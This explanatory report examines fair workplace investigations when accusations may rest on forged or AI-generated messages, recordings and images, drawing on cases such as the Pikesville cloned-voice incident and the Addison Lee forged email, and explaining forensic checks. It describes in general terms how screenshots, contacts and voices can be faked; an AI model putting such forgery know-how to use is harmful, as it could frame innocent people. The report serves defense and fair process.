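# Due process when workplace accusations may rest on synthetic digital evidence

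## What counts as synthetic evidence, and what a fair process requires

Synthetic evidence is a message, document, image, recording or video that software has made or materially altered and that someone offers as genuine. An ordinary photo editor can produce it, but the recent concern is with generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, pictures, sound or video on request. Employers face the problem when a complaint of harassment, threats or dishonesty rests on digital evidence. A forged message may implicate an innocent employee, and the possibility of forgery may also help a guilty employee deny a real one.

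In an invented case, Maria Keller, a payroll clerk, brings the personnel department a screenshot of five abusive text messages, one of which contains a threat. The name at the top of the screen is Tom Reyes, who works in the same office. Reyes says he never sent them. Nobody else saw them arrive, and both phones are privately owned.

The employer can make two errors. It could punish Reyes for messages he did not write, which is a wrongful finding. Or it could drop the complaint when he did write them, which is missed misconduct and sends Keller back to working near someone who has threatened her. More caution about screenshots makes a wrongful finding less likely but missed misconduct more likely, because it helps Reyes whether or not he is telling the truth. The advantage this gives a guilty person is called the liar's dividend.

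Tracey Diamond, an employment lawyer, considers a similar situation in which an employee reports a colleague and hands over a sexual voicemail and a nude photo. If the evidence is real, she writes, the employer must act against the colleague. If it is fabricated, the employer must act against the complainant or risk a harassment complaint from the colleague. So concluding that Keller's screenshot is fake amounts to accusing Keller, and that accusation can be just as mistaken as the original one. An employer that cannot tell whether the evidence is real may have to conclude only that the complaint is unproven, which punishes nobody but may leave real misconduct unaddressed.

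Serioux and Zhang (2025), in *Deepfakes and Digital Harassment*, observe that employers' internal investigators often used to assume a photo, video or recording was real and leave the accused to prove otherwise. Whether that practice is still defensible depends a good deal on how hard such evidence is to forge now.

### What it takes to fake each kind of item

In this report, synthetic evidence means AI-generated material that someone passes off as made without AI. Workplace disputes concern this unacknowledged kind. The term excludes what Thomson Reuters calls acknowledged AI-generated evidence, such as a video reconstruction of an accident that an expert openly uses AI to build.

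**Messages and screenshots** are the easiest to forge, and forging them doesn't require AI. Envista Forensics, a firm that examines digital evidence, describes how Photoshop, the free editor GIMP or a phone app can change the date, time, wording or sender in a picture of a text conversation. Some forgeries don't even require an editor, because the name at the top of a conversation is whatever the phone's owner typed into the contact list. Keller could save a second phone's number under "Tom Reyes" and text herself.

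Fabricated digital evidence in workplace disputes is older than today's AI image generators. In *Rossbach et al. v. Montefiore Medical Center et al* (2023), decided by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, a hospital nurse's main evidence of sexual harassment was an image of three text messages, supposedly from her supervisor. The trial court found that she had fabricated it. She had produced the image in May 2020, before the public had image generators that could write a legible sentence, and nothing in the opinion suggests that AI was involved.

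AI has changed how much work it takes to forge a record. In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) review the image generators on sale or free to download as of October 1, 2026, and identify the features that matter for forgery. Developers advertise readable text in many languages and page layouts that resemble real documents. Users can also ask for a specific correction, such as a different date or a smaller font, and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. Cheap, fast versions let a forger make many attempts and keep the best. Wu and colleagues warn that these descriptions come from vendors rather than from tests of reliability, and that no public data show how often people misuse the models. Still, Heaton, Cleary and Navin, in *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, took a crude fake group message from a California lawsuit and used a popular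 consumer model to make a convincing version.

**Emails** are as easy to fake as screenshots when they are presented as printouts or pictures. An email in the company's own mail system is much harder to plant, because the forger needs access to the mailbox or the server. But a stolen password or an unlocked computer gives that access, and the forger can then send a genuine email from someone else's account. AI helps mainly with the wording. Wu and colleagues cite 2025 Reuters tests in which chatbots helped write convincing phishing messages, and the same skill can be used to plausibly imitate a colleague's style.

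**Voice recordings** once took expertise to fake. Current systems can copy a voice from a sample of three to ten seconds, without retraining for each new speaker, according to *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026). A voicemail greeting is long enough to provide that sample. Consumer Reports examined six commercial products in March 2025 and found that four lacked basic steps against unauthorized cloning, as described in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* Four of the six made a custom voice for free, and NBC Miami reported that the other two charged $5 and $1, though those prices are more than a year and a half old. One of the paid services required live speech, but the testers got around that by playing a recording from a computer.

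Voice clones are good but not perfect. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026), three listeners heard a genuine clip from a meeting and a clone speaking the same words, then chose which was real. They would pick a perfect clone half the time. They picked clones from Qwen3-TTS, the best openly available system, in 27% or 36% of rounds, depending on its settings, and clones from three rival systems in 9% or less. Three listeners are a small panel, and the test was easier than an investigator's task, since an investigator almost never has a genuine recording of the same words to compare. *VIPBench* (Tang, 2026) collected judgments from 1,290 listeners about the voices of 100 public figures. In 41% of responses to a clone paired with a real recording of the same speaker, listeners thought the two were different people. However, a forger can make several clones and use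 the one that sounds right, and a short, angry voicemail gives the listener little to go on.

**Images** of a real person in an invented scene are deepfakes, a term for synthetic audio, pictures or video showing someone saying or doing what they did not. The forger supplies photographs of the person for the model to copy. Wu and colleagues report that one Google model, Nano Banana Pro, accepts up to fourteen such pictures and keeps as many as five people recognizable from one image to the next. Investigators' common instinct to trust photographs that agree with each other is therefore less reliable, because agreement proves very little if all the photographs were generated from the same source pictures. Some capable models can also be downloaded for free and run on a private computer, without a commercial service's filters or account records.

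Making synthetic evidence takes little skill. The OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Submitted in Chinese Court Case* (2025) describes a rental dispute in Hubei, China, in which a party's representative filed AI-made photographs. The judge noticed the generator's watermark, which the representative could have cropped out.

**Video** has been the hardest to fake well, but it is getting easier. The same California lawsuit, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, included a video of a witness whose face barely moved. Heaton and colleagues call the video primitive by current standards and write that anyone with an inexpensive monthly subscription can now make a better one in moments. Sound and picture no longer need separate tools. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) describes a small addition that lets a model that already generates video with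 sound reproduce a chosen person's voice.

For the employer in the invented case, the look of Keller's screenshot therefore proves almost nothing. It was weak proof before AI, too, but voicemails, photos and video, which used to settle an argument about a screenshot, are now also becoming less reliable as proof.

### The vocabulary of proof

Authentication means showing that an item is what the person offering it, the proponent, says it is. The person contesting it is the opponent. The bar is low in US federal courts, where Rule 901(a) requires the proponent to provide only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is genuine (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Rule 901. Authenticating or Identifying Evidence*, 2011). The judge leaves the decision about whether it is genuine to whoever weighs the facts, according to a legal text on vLex. The text adds that an authentic document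 may contain lies. For example, proof that Reyes sent a message claiming that Keller stole money would not establish whether Keller stole it.

Four kinds of technical record help with authentication:

- Metadata is data stored with a file or message about its making, such as the time, the device and the software. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it more briefly as "data about data". A screenshot has its own metadata, which describe the screenshot and not the messages in it.
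- A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different code, as NIST's *Digital Fingerprint* puts it. If the personnel department computes a hash on the day Keller hands over her file, it can later show that nobody has altered the file since. The hash cannot show what happened before that day.
- Chain of custody is the record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it. NIST's *Chain of Custody* also asks for the purpose of each transfer. A screenshot that reached the employer by way of a group chat and two managers has a poor one.
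- A provenance record is information attached to a file about where it came from and how someone edited it, often with a cryptographic signature.

Detection software is a separate aid that can make two kinds of error. It can flag a genuine item as synthetic (a false alarm) or pass a synthetic item as genuine (a miss). If the software misses a forgery by Keller, the employer is more likely to wrongly find against Reyes. If it flags Keller's genuine screenshot as synthetic, the employer is more likely to miss real misconduct. The effects are reversed if Reyes offers the item, such as a recording that supports his alibi.

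Even with good technical evidence, someone has to decide how much certainty a finding requires. The usual standard in civil cases is preponderance of the evidence, which the Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a model jury instruction, explains as "more probably true than not true". British lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard, and under the Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof*, jurors need a firm belief that the claim is highly probable. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is higher still.

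Employers often apply a different test. Diamond describes the US employer's task as reaching a conclusion on "reasonable belief" that the conduct occurred. Brightmine's *Deal with misconduct at work* states that in British unfair dismissal law, the employer has to show a genuine and reasonable belief in the employee's guilt. Passing such a test depends on the quality of the employer's reasoning, and an employer can pass it and still be wrong about what happened. Reyes could lose his job over a forgery and have no claim if the investigation was reasonable, so it matters a great deal what a reasonable investigation includes.

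### The elements of due process

Due process is fair procedure before a penalty. Its core requirements are notice of the accusation, access to the evidence, a chance to respond and an unbiased decision-maker. In the United States, the constitutional right to due process restrains only federal and state governments, according to EBSCO's *Due process (procedural) and the Supreme Court*. A public school board must therefore provide it to many of its staff. Private companies have no such constitutional duty, although contracts and statutes may impose some of the same requirements.

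The leading case on dismissal is Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill. The board hired James Loudermill as a security guard in 1979, after he had written on his application that he had no felony conviction. It then discovered a 1968 conviction for grand larceny and dismissed him for dishonesty without giving him an opportunity to respond, according to the opinion on Justia. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that a tenured public employee must have three things before dismissal: notice of the charges, "an explanation of the employer's evidence", and an opportunity to give the employee's side (quoted in Education Week, 1985). The hearing need not settle the matter. The summary of the case on vLex describes it as "an initial check against mistaken decisions", to determine whether there are reasonable grounds to believe the charges.

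Loudermill did not dispute that his conviction existed, so an explanation of the evidence was enough for him to argue about what it meant. But if a manager merely tells Reyes that the company has abusive messages from him, he can only deny it. With a copy of the file, he can point out that the number is not his, or that he was on a flight at the time shown. When the dispute is over whether an item is real, fairness therefore requires more than the minimum in *Loudermill*. The accused needs the item itself, in the best version the employer has, and time to examine it.

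US courts often decide how much procedure is due by weighing three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which EBSCO's *Procedural due process* introduces: the private interest at stake, the risk of error together with the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. Easy forgery raises the risk of error, which strengthens the argument for safeguards such as inspecting the original device, even when the job at stake and the employer's budget stay the same.

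Britain takes a different approach to reach a similar standard. *Step 1*, guidance from Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, tells employers to gather evidence from all sides and find out whether there is a case to answer.

### What employers, courts and platforms can find out

The formal rules of evidence that govern courts do not apply to workplace investigations in the United Kingdom, as the law firm Farrer & Co notes, and the same is broadly true of private employers in the United States. This lets an employer act in days, but its power to gather evidence is limited. It can search its own mail server, chat logs and company phones, and it can interview people. It generally cannot compel Keller or Reyes to hand over a private phone, put either of them under oath, or order a telephone company to produce records. If Reyes volunteers his phone and the messages are not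 on it, their absence proves little, as Diamond points out, because he could have deleted them.

A court can do far more. In the hospital case, the employer learned the truth about the text messages only because the nurse had sued. The lawsuit let it question her under oath, demand the original image file and the phone, and put a forensic expert's report before a judge. When she failed to give the right passcode for one phone and disposed of another, the judge treated that as destruction of evidence. The judge found clear and convincing evidence of forgery, dismissed her remaining claims and ordered payment of $157,026 in fees and costs. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal but sent back the part of the penalty that fell on her lawyers, because the judge had not expressly found that they acted in bad faith. The finding of forgery came eleven months after the image was first produced.

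No employer can leave Keller and Reyes at adjoining desks for that long. Interim measures, which are temporary and reversible steps such as paid leave or separating the two, can give the employer some time, but it will eventually decide on less evidence than a court would have. Courts also have limits. Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?* reports that the court in *Mendones* suspected further alterations but lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine every exhibit.

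If someone posts the disputed messages or an intimate deepfake of Reyes on an online platform, the platform may hold records that nobody else has, such as which account uploaded the file and when. But it has no witnesses and knows nothing about the office. It can remove the item, label it or leave it up, sometimes under a deadline. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, as Serioux and Zhang describe it, gives platforms 48 hours to act on a victim's request to remove intimate images posted without consent, which is too short for a hearing or a forensic report. A lower standard for removing a post is easier to accept because the platform can restore it and the uploader does not lose a job over it. An employer should therefore infer little from a removal, which shows that the image fell under the platform's rules but not who made it or whether it is genuine.

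## Documented cases of fabricated evidence and of genuine evidence called fake

The dispute between Keller and Reyes is invented, but a few real ones have left public records. Some forgeries have been proved in court or admitted by the forger, while others have only been alleged in a lawsuit. Several of these cases didn't involve AI. The fullest record comes from a high school outside Baltimore, where an employee cloned the principal's voice.

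### The cloned voice at Pikesville High School

Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School, had worked in Baltimore County's public schools for 27 years. Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, had been hired by the county in 2023. By January 2024 the two men were in conflict. Eiswert had started an investigation into improper payments by Darien to an athletics coach who was also his roommate, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. In *‘Life will never be the same’*, Segelbaum and Griffin (2025) reported from the court hearing that Eiswert also told police he had spoken to Darien about not renewing his contract because of poor performance.

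On January 17, 2024, two teachers received a recording from a Gmail account with the subject line "Pikesville Principal — Disturbing Recording". In it, a voice that sounded like Eiswert's made antisemitic remarks and, Newsday reported, expressed frustration with Black students and their test-taking. The clip was on social media about half an hour later. One Instagram account that shared it had more than 250,000 followers.

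Police interviewed Eiswert that day. He denied making the remarks, said he thought someone had used AI, and named Darien, whom he called "technologically savvy" (Lockman and Valera, *Baltimore man takes plea deal after allegedly framing a former principal*). The school system immediately removed Eiswert from the school. Angry callers flooded the front desk, and staff said they felt unsafe. Eiswert received threats, including one saying the world would be better off with him dead.

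Police linked the Gmail account to Darien. Catalin Grigoras, who directs the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver, found traces of AI-generated content in the audio. He concluded that someone had later edited the clip and added background noise to make it more realistic. Police had a warrant for Darien's phone but could not get into it for nine months. Detectives eventually learned that he had searched for "AI Voice Cloning", paid for a subscription to a cloning website and uploaded a recording of a private conversation with Eiswert from 2023. His Gmail account contained a file named "Pikesville Principal Being Racist.mp3".

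Police arrested Darien in April 2024, before they had unlocked the phone. On April 28, 2025, he entered an Alford plea to one misdemeanor, disturbing school operations, which means he accepted that prosecutors had enough evidence to convict him but did not admit guilt. Prosecutors dropped charges of theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness. They asked for six months in jail, and the judge gave him four. The fabrication therefore counts as proved but not admitted, although Darien told the judge that he took responsibility "for my part". Maryland later passed a law criminalizing some uses of deepfakes. It took effect in October 2026, according to WCBM's *Former High School AD at center AI scandal pleads guilty* (2026).

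Removing Eiswert on the first day is easier to defend than the district's later conduct as his lawsuit describes it. In January 2025 he sued the school system, Darien and several colleagues for defamation and for negligence in hiring and supervising Darien. According to K-12 Dive, he alleged that the district removed him even though his union had told it that forensic experts considered the recording fraudulent, "and possibly entirely fabricated using AI tools". He also alleged that the district never corrected the record while threats and public abuse continued. If that is accurate, the district turned what could have been an interim measure into something close to a public finding of guilt.

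No court decided whether it was. The parties settled in the autumn of 2025, and the court records did not give the terms. The school system said it could not share them, and The Banner filed a public records request. No one appears to have reported the terms since. Eiswert now runs a middle school in the same county.

The school system could not have searched a Gmail account or unlocked a private phone, but it could have considered two other facts. The recording supposedly captured a conversation with an assistant principal, and a school has few assistant principals to question. The man Eiswert named was also under investigation at Eiswert's request. Neither fact would have proved the clip fake, but together they were a good reason to keep the question open and to say so publicly.

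### A forged email at Addison Lee

Employers can also produce forgeries. Addison Lee, a London taxi and courier company, defended itself against drivers' claims for holiday pay and the minimum wage partly by arguing that it no longer punished drivers for refusing jobs. Its evidence included an email dated July 8, 2020, in which Patrick Gallagher, the chief operating officer, told the operations team not to apply bans or suspensions. In fact, Bill Kelly, the operations director, had written that text on September 12, 2024. The Employment Tribunals' judgment in *Mr H Afshar & Others v Addison Lee Limited* (2025) describes how he did it, and his account does not involve AI.

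Gallagher believed he had once sent such an instruction and repeatedly asked Kelly to find it. At Kelly's request, the IT department searched the company's email archive and found various emails from Gallagher, but not that one. Kelly took one of them, sent on July 8, 2020, with the subject line "RE: Driver sheets". He replaced the text, kept the date, time and recipients, and forwarded the email to Gallagher. That evening Gallagher removed the older emails underneath it and sent it to the company's lawyers.

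A careful reader could have spotted flaws in the forged email. It opened with "Bill and Kevin", but no recipient was called Kevin, and the subject line belonged to another conversation. It still ended up in an 8,860-page file prepared for the hearing, and two managers cited it in their witness statements. One of them, Kevin Valentine, wrote that he remembered an emailed instruction of this kind. He may have sincerely believed that, but anyone reading the file would have thought his memory and the email confirmed each other.

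The company uncovered the forgery through its own checks. In October 2024 its lawyers received an email with the same time, recipients and subject line as the one in the file, and the IT team could find no original of the file's version. When senior managers confronted Kelly on October 24, he admitted the forgery. The company told the drivers three days later, just before the hearing began.

The forgery is admitted, but the reasons for it are disputed. Kelly said he never intended anyone to use the email in the case. Gallagher said that when Kelly mentioned how easy it was to change old emails, he immediately rejected the idea. Employment Judge Hyams doubted that Kelly had told the whole truth, because there was no apparent reason to create the email except to support Gallagher's account. The judge concluded that both men had acted improperly, and that Gallagher had at the least put unfair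 pressure on Kelly to "find" the email.

The judge declined to strike out any of the company's defense but took the forgery into account wherever either man's credibility mattered. The drivers largely won on their employment status in January 2025. That December the judge ordered Addison Lee to pay part of their legal costs, likely to be about £200,000, according to *Addison Lee’s ‘vexatious, abusive and unreasonable’ conduct called out* (2025) by Leigh Day, the law firm that represented the drivers.

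The lawyers received a forwarded copy of the email, and anyone can edit the text of a forwarded email. The original was in an archive that only the company could search. An employee facing dismissal over a similar email could not check it unless the employer gave them the archived original.

### The Texas informant and other forgeries

In Texas, an informant gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence that led a grand jury to indict an innocent person. Prosecutors later dropped the case without giving a reason in the court file. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, and the details became public only at the sentencing hearing in January 2026, in *United States v. Hernandez*. The case appears in the May 2026 meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the evidence rules for US federal courts.

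The falsification was admitted in the guilty plea, but nobody has shown that AI was involved, as *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) also points out. The informant could have staged a scene, edited a real recording or lied about what it showed. The case still shows that false recordings can convince people with far greater investigative powers than an employer has.

This report discusses three other cases later. In *Rossbach*, the hospital case, a court found that a nurse had fabricated text messages. In *Vasquez v. Empress Ambulance Service* (2016), a dismissed ambulance worker alleged that a colleague had doctored messages to get her fired. In *Mendones*, a housing dispute, a judge found that the plaintiffs had submitted AI-generated video. Pikesville is therefore the only workplace case among these with proof that AI was used to incriminate a colleague.

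### Employees accused of making deepfakes

An employer can also discipline someone for making synthetic material. A biotechnology teacher in Texas says IDEA Public Schools, a charter school network, disciplined him on that accusation without good evidence. He filed a federal lawsuit on August 26, 2026, and is representing himself. *Teacher says IDEA Public Schools fired him over ‘deepfake AI’ claim* (Romero, 2026) summarizes the complaint.

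The teacher says he found a suspected drug within students' reach and warned colleagues in a group chat, and that a principal deleted his message. He alleges that administrators later combined unrelated incidents into a false disciplinary record accusing him of using "deepfake AI". IDEA fired him on December 10, 2025. His claims include retaliation, sex and age discrimination, and denial of due process. All of this is alleged, and no court had ruled when Romero's article appeared the day after the filing.

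His most specific claim is that IDEA's own audit of his keystrokes and network traffic confirmed that he had not visited any AI image-generation websites. If the audit did find this, it helps him but does not rule out that he made the material, because he could have used a private phone or a program that runs offline. IDEA would then need other evidence that he made it.

In 2021, prosecutors in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, charged Raffaela Spone with harassing girls on her daughter's cheerleading team and said she had made deepfakes of them, including a video of one girl vaping. News outlets around the world repeated the story. Specialists who examined the vaping video doubted that it was a deepfake, and prosecutors dropped that part of the case within months. In 2022 a jury convicted Spone of harassment over anonymous messages. Although the case did not come from a workplace, it shows the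 risk of treating a claim that evidence is AI-generated as a finding. The deepfake accusation was unproven, and the girl's denial that the video was real had been enough to prompt it.

### Genuine evidence called fake

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real recording because it could be fake. Workplace examples are hard to find in public records, but courts have dealt with several in 2026. Daniel Capra, a law professor who advises the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, collected them in a memo for the committee's May meeting.

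In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man who sued a casino after a fight with its security staff claimed that police body camera and casino footage contained "deepfake insertions" of words he had never spoken. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's video. The police department's systems administrator said in a sworn statement that the department could not add material to its footage, and a forensic analyst found the casino's files authentic. The judge watched the footage, saw no sign of alteration and rejected the deepfake claim.

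In *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa man on trial for sexual abuse argued that a video of the abuse might be a deepfake. The appeals court found nothing in the record to support him and upheld the decision to show the jury the video, though he had been able to make the same argument at trial. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a defendant said a recorded phone call about a settlement was a deepfake of his voice. The court accepted the recording because someone who knew his voice identified it. The recording may well be genuine, but Capra points out that a good clone can fool people who know the speaker.

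Suspicion that evidence is fake can keep it out of court without proof. In *Matter of M.S.*, New York's highest court held, by four votes to three, that the side offering videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child had not properly authenticated them. The majority mentioned the growing number of deepfakes and the technical skills of a person who had possessed the videos. Judge Singas, dissenting, called the deepfake defense "patently baseless". Nobody established that the videos were fake, so the court may have excluded genuine evidence of child abuse.

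In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron argued that the more people learn about convincing forgeries, the easier it becomes for someone to deny a genuine recording. They called this advantage the liar's dividend. Training staff to watch for deepfakes may therefore make false denials more believable, even though it makes a wrongful finding less likely.

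Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real political scandals. Some then saw the politician falsely dismiss the story as misinformation, either by suggesting that it is hard to know what is true or by rallying supporters against opponents. For comparison, others saw an apology or no response.

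Both kinds of false denial increased support for the politician, and they worked better than apologizing or staying silent. They worked against written reports of a scandal but were largely ineffective against video. This puts Keller at a disadvantage, because Keller's evidence is text. The result for video may not hold up as well now, because the experiments predate today's video generators.

Political surveys are an imperfect guide to workplace investigations. Participants judged a public figure from a short report and could not ask questions, whereas an investigator can ask Reyes where he was, examine his phone if he agrees, and compare his answers with other records. But an investigator who likes Reyes or needs him on a project may accept a convenient denial as readily as a loyal voter would.

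In an earlier experiment, reported in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama to 2,005 people in Britain. Participants were more likely to be unsure about the video than to believe it, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. Schiff and colleagues, by contrast, found that politicians' false denials did not reduce trust in the media overall. The results are compatible because watching a deepfake is different from reading a politician's denial. It remains uncertain whether one well-publicized forgery in an office would make staff doubt everything else.

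Judges can limit the liar's dividend by rejecting claims of fakery that have no specific basis. The meeting papers cite a 2019 appeal in which the court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily anyone can fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case. They also cite *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), in which a federal judge overturned a judgment for the defense after its lawyer told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". An employer can apply the same principle by asking Reyes why he thinks these particular messages are fake. But an innocent person may have no better answer than "I didn't send them", especially before seeing the file.

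### How often this happens

The best count comes from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts. In January 2026 it surveyed all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, along with the judges of two specialist courts, and 931 (45%) replied. Fifteen of them, about 2%, said that someone in one of their cases had challenged a photo, video or recording as a deepfake. Ten of the fifteen had seen one such challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four each, for a total of 24 to 28 challenges.

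These are challenges, not confirmed deepfakes. The researchers were able to find the court files for just four of the cases that judges mentioned:

- One was the Texas informant case, where the evidence was false but nobody has shown that AI was used.
- In a lawsuit between a law firm and its former partner Jason Cyrulnik, one side filed its expert report too late for the court to settle whether a video was AI-generated or manipulated.
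- Another dispute was about zooming in on a genuine video.
- The last file contained no trace of a dispute about evidence.

None of the four is therefore a confirmed deepfake. The survey also defined a deepfake as an image, video or audio recording made with AI, which excludes an email like Addison Lee's or a screenshot of messages faked by renaming a contact. Employers are probably most likely to see these kinds of forgeries, because they are the easiest to make.

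More than half of the judges did not reply, and their experience may differ. Judges who had seen a deepfake challenge may have been more inclined to reply, which would make 2% too high for judges as a whole. Federal judges also see few family disputes, which state courts handle. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who described family cases as a hotbed for fabricated images.

Public databases of these cases are at an early stage. Matthew Lee, a British barrister, announced an international database of deepfakes in court cases on February 22, 2026. *Introducing the AI Deepfake Database, 47 UK Hallucination Cases* (Lee, 2026) reports that it had eleven entries at the time and that he knew of others he had yet to add. Lee expected the number to grow quickly, as had his count of court filings with citations invented by AI, which had reached 47 in the UK alone. Invented citations are easy to detect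 because anyone can look up the case and find that it doesn't exist, but a voicemail can't be checked that way.

A survey of teachers suggests that far more school employees have been targets of sexually explicit deepfakes than the handful of lawsuits would indicate. The Center for Democracy and Technology asked teachers about the 2023–24 school year, according to K-12 Dive. Among those who had heard of such deepfakes being shared at their school, 43% said that some of the images depicted staff. Most of these images probably never became evidence in a disciplinary case.

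The number of known cases is a lower bound on the number of forgeries, mainly because a successful forgery is never recorded as one. Lawsuits and surveys include only the forgeries that someone suspected. If Reyes loses his job over fake messages and cannot prove they were fake, his file will list him as a harasser. The Texas informant's evidence looked genuine to prosecutors when they sought the indictment. Addison Lee's email might have stayed in the file if the IT team hadn't looked for the original.

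Other cases stay in personnel files. An employer that discovers a fake screenshot can dismiss the person who made it, or accept a resignation, without telling anyone outside the company. Employees often cannot afford to sue, and those who do may settle on private terms, as Eiswert did. The same secrecy hides genuine complaints that an employer dropped because the accused said "that's AI". Neither the judges' survey nor Lee's database can show how often employers accept fake evidence or reject genuine evidence, so an investigator cannot use the survey's fifteen judges out of 929 as the chance that a particular screenshot is fake.

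## How to check a disputed message or screenshot

To check whether Keller's screenshot is genuine, the employer has to look for the records that real messages would have left behind. The screenshot is a picture of a screen, so it lacks the sender's number, the time the network delivered each message and the identifier the app gave it. The picture file does contain some data. Finch, in *how to spot falsified evidence in mobile device screenshots*, explains that Apple devices insert tags that refer to Apple, and that an examiner can compare the file's creation time with the clock visible in the picture. A mismatch needs an explanation, but a match shows only that a phone displayed this picture at that time, and the conversation could still be fake. According to *Using Text Messages in Trial* (2015), if you have only the screenshot, the only way to prove that it is real is to testify about how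 you took it.

An investigator should ask separately whether anyone sent the messages, which account or number they came from, and who wrote them. Good evidence on one question may not answer the others. A phone company's record could show that Reyes's number texted Keller at 9:14 p.m., but someone else could have written the text if Reyes left his phone unlocked on a desk. Investigators usually infer who wrote a message from circumstances, such as who had the phone, who knew the passcode and whether the message mentions something that only a few people knew.

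The app that carried the messages also matters. As DFIR Philosophy's *its not just text message* (2025) points out, people use "text message" for SMS, iMessage, RCS, WhatsApp, Snapchat and Signal, although examiners may have to collect each differently. SMS, the oldest kind, travels over the phone network. The others travel over the internet and leave their records in different places.

### The two phones

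If Reyes sent the messages, his phone should have them in his conversation with Keller, along with her number and the times. The employer can usually inspect a company phone, but it needs Reyes's consent to look at a private one. Finding the messages there would nearly settle whether someone sent them and from which account. Not finding them would prove little. Reyes could have deleted them, set the app to erase messages automatically, or used a tablet or computer linked to the same account. A colleague who borrowed his phone could also have sent the messages and deleted them before putting it back.

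Keller has more reason to cooperate. With her consent, an investigator can watch her open the conversation, tap the name at the top to show the number behind it, and scroll through the messages before and after. This takes a few minutes and exposes a renamed contact. The State Bar of Michigan advises lawyers to have clients who collect their own messages note the date and time, the phone's model and its operating system version. Such details can be decisive, as they were in *Rossbach*.

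Even a conversation viewed on the phone itself can be fake. Some apps let the user compose a message and attribute it to any name or contact, according to Vestige's *assuring your text messaging evidence is not spoofed*. An examiner has to check the underlying data to detect this.

### Backups and the message database

Many phones regularly back up to a computer or an online account. If Keller received the messages in March, a backup from April should include them. A backup that predates the dispute is especially valuable, because any forged messages in it would have to have been planned before Keller had an obvious reason to fake them. Backups can also preserve what someone later deleted. *Toward a new tool to extract the Evidence from a Memory Card* (2016) describes tests on a BlackBerry in which WhatsApp left six backup databases alongside the current one. A deleted message disappeared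 from the current database and from later backups but remained in earlier ones. BlackBerrys are now rare and WhatsApp has changed how it stores backups, but comparing copies from different dates still works.

The phone's owner controls the backups and may have turned them off. Newer backups often overwrite older ones, and some use encryption that even the company storing them cannot undo. A backup made after a forgery will contain the forgery.

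A phone stores each message as a database entry, which typically includes the text, the other party's number, the time and whether the phone sent or received the message. Vestige describes an Android phone on which a message looked real on the screen, but its database entry listed an app called FakeTextMessage as the creator. Deleting a message may only mark its space as free, so the text can survive until the phone writes over it. Gaps in the numbering of entries can show that entries are missing, but not what they contained.

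An ordinary user cannot see this database. An examiner reads it from a forensic image, a complete copy of the phone made with specialist tools. The State Bar of Michigan calls forensic imaging the most comprehensive way to collect text messages. It generally requires the phone, its passcode and the owner's cooperation. A technically skilled person can alter a database, and anyone can change a phone's clock before sending a message, but doing either without leaving inconsistencies is harder than editing a picture.

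### Carrier and service records

The phone carriers' records are useful because neither Keller nor Reyes can edit them. A carrier's invoice may list the date, time, sending number and receiving number of each text, according to Vestige, but it will rarely show what a text said. *Evidence Collection Series* explains that carriers commonly keep records of sending and receiving but store the content only very briefly, if at all.

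Keller and Reyes can each request their own carrier records, and the employer can get those for company phones. Getting other records generally takes a subpoena. An investigator should ask for both people's records if possible, because some services let a stranger send an SMS that appears to come from another person's number. Keller's phone would then show Reyes's number, but Reyes's carrier would have no record of an outgoing text. Keller could be telling the truth about receiving the message, and Reyes about not sending it. A PDF of a bill is easy to edit, so it is safer to watch the person download it from the carrier's website.

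These invoices don't list individual iMessage or WhatsApp messages, which the carrier sees only as internet data. Apple and WhatsApp may have records of when an account was opened or last used and from which internet address, but an employer usually needs a court's help to get those records.

### The employer's own mail and chat logs

If Reyes had used the company's email or chat system, the employer could check the message within hours. The server may still have a message that both people deleted from their own view. Sign-in logs can show which device and internet address used the account at the time, which helps establish who wrote the message. If Reyes's account had sent a threat from an unfamiliar laptop while he was in a recorded meeting, the employer would have good reason to suspect a stolen password.

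Logs go missing too, usually because the company set them to expire. An administrator may be able to alter or delete them, so someone outside the dispute should retrieve them. Addison Lee instead relied on the forger to find the original email.

### How an email signature works

Many emails have a further safeguard called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), a digital signature that the sender's mail server adds automatically. It has nothing to do with the name and job title at the bottom of the message. It works as follows:

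1. The owner of a domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign, creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key on its mail server and publishes the public key in the internet's directory of domains.
2. When someone sends an email, the server computes a hash of the body.
3. The server uses the private key to sign that hash together with selected lines from the top of the email. These always include the "From" line and usually the date, subject and recipients. It attaches the signature to the email as an extra line that most mail programs hide.
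4. The receiving server looks up the public key, checks the signature and computes the hash again. If anyone has changed a word of the body or of a signed line, the check fails.
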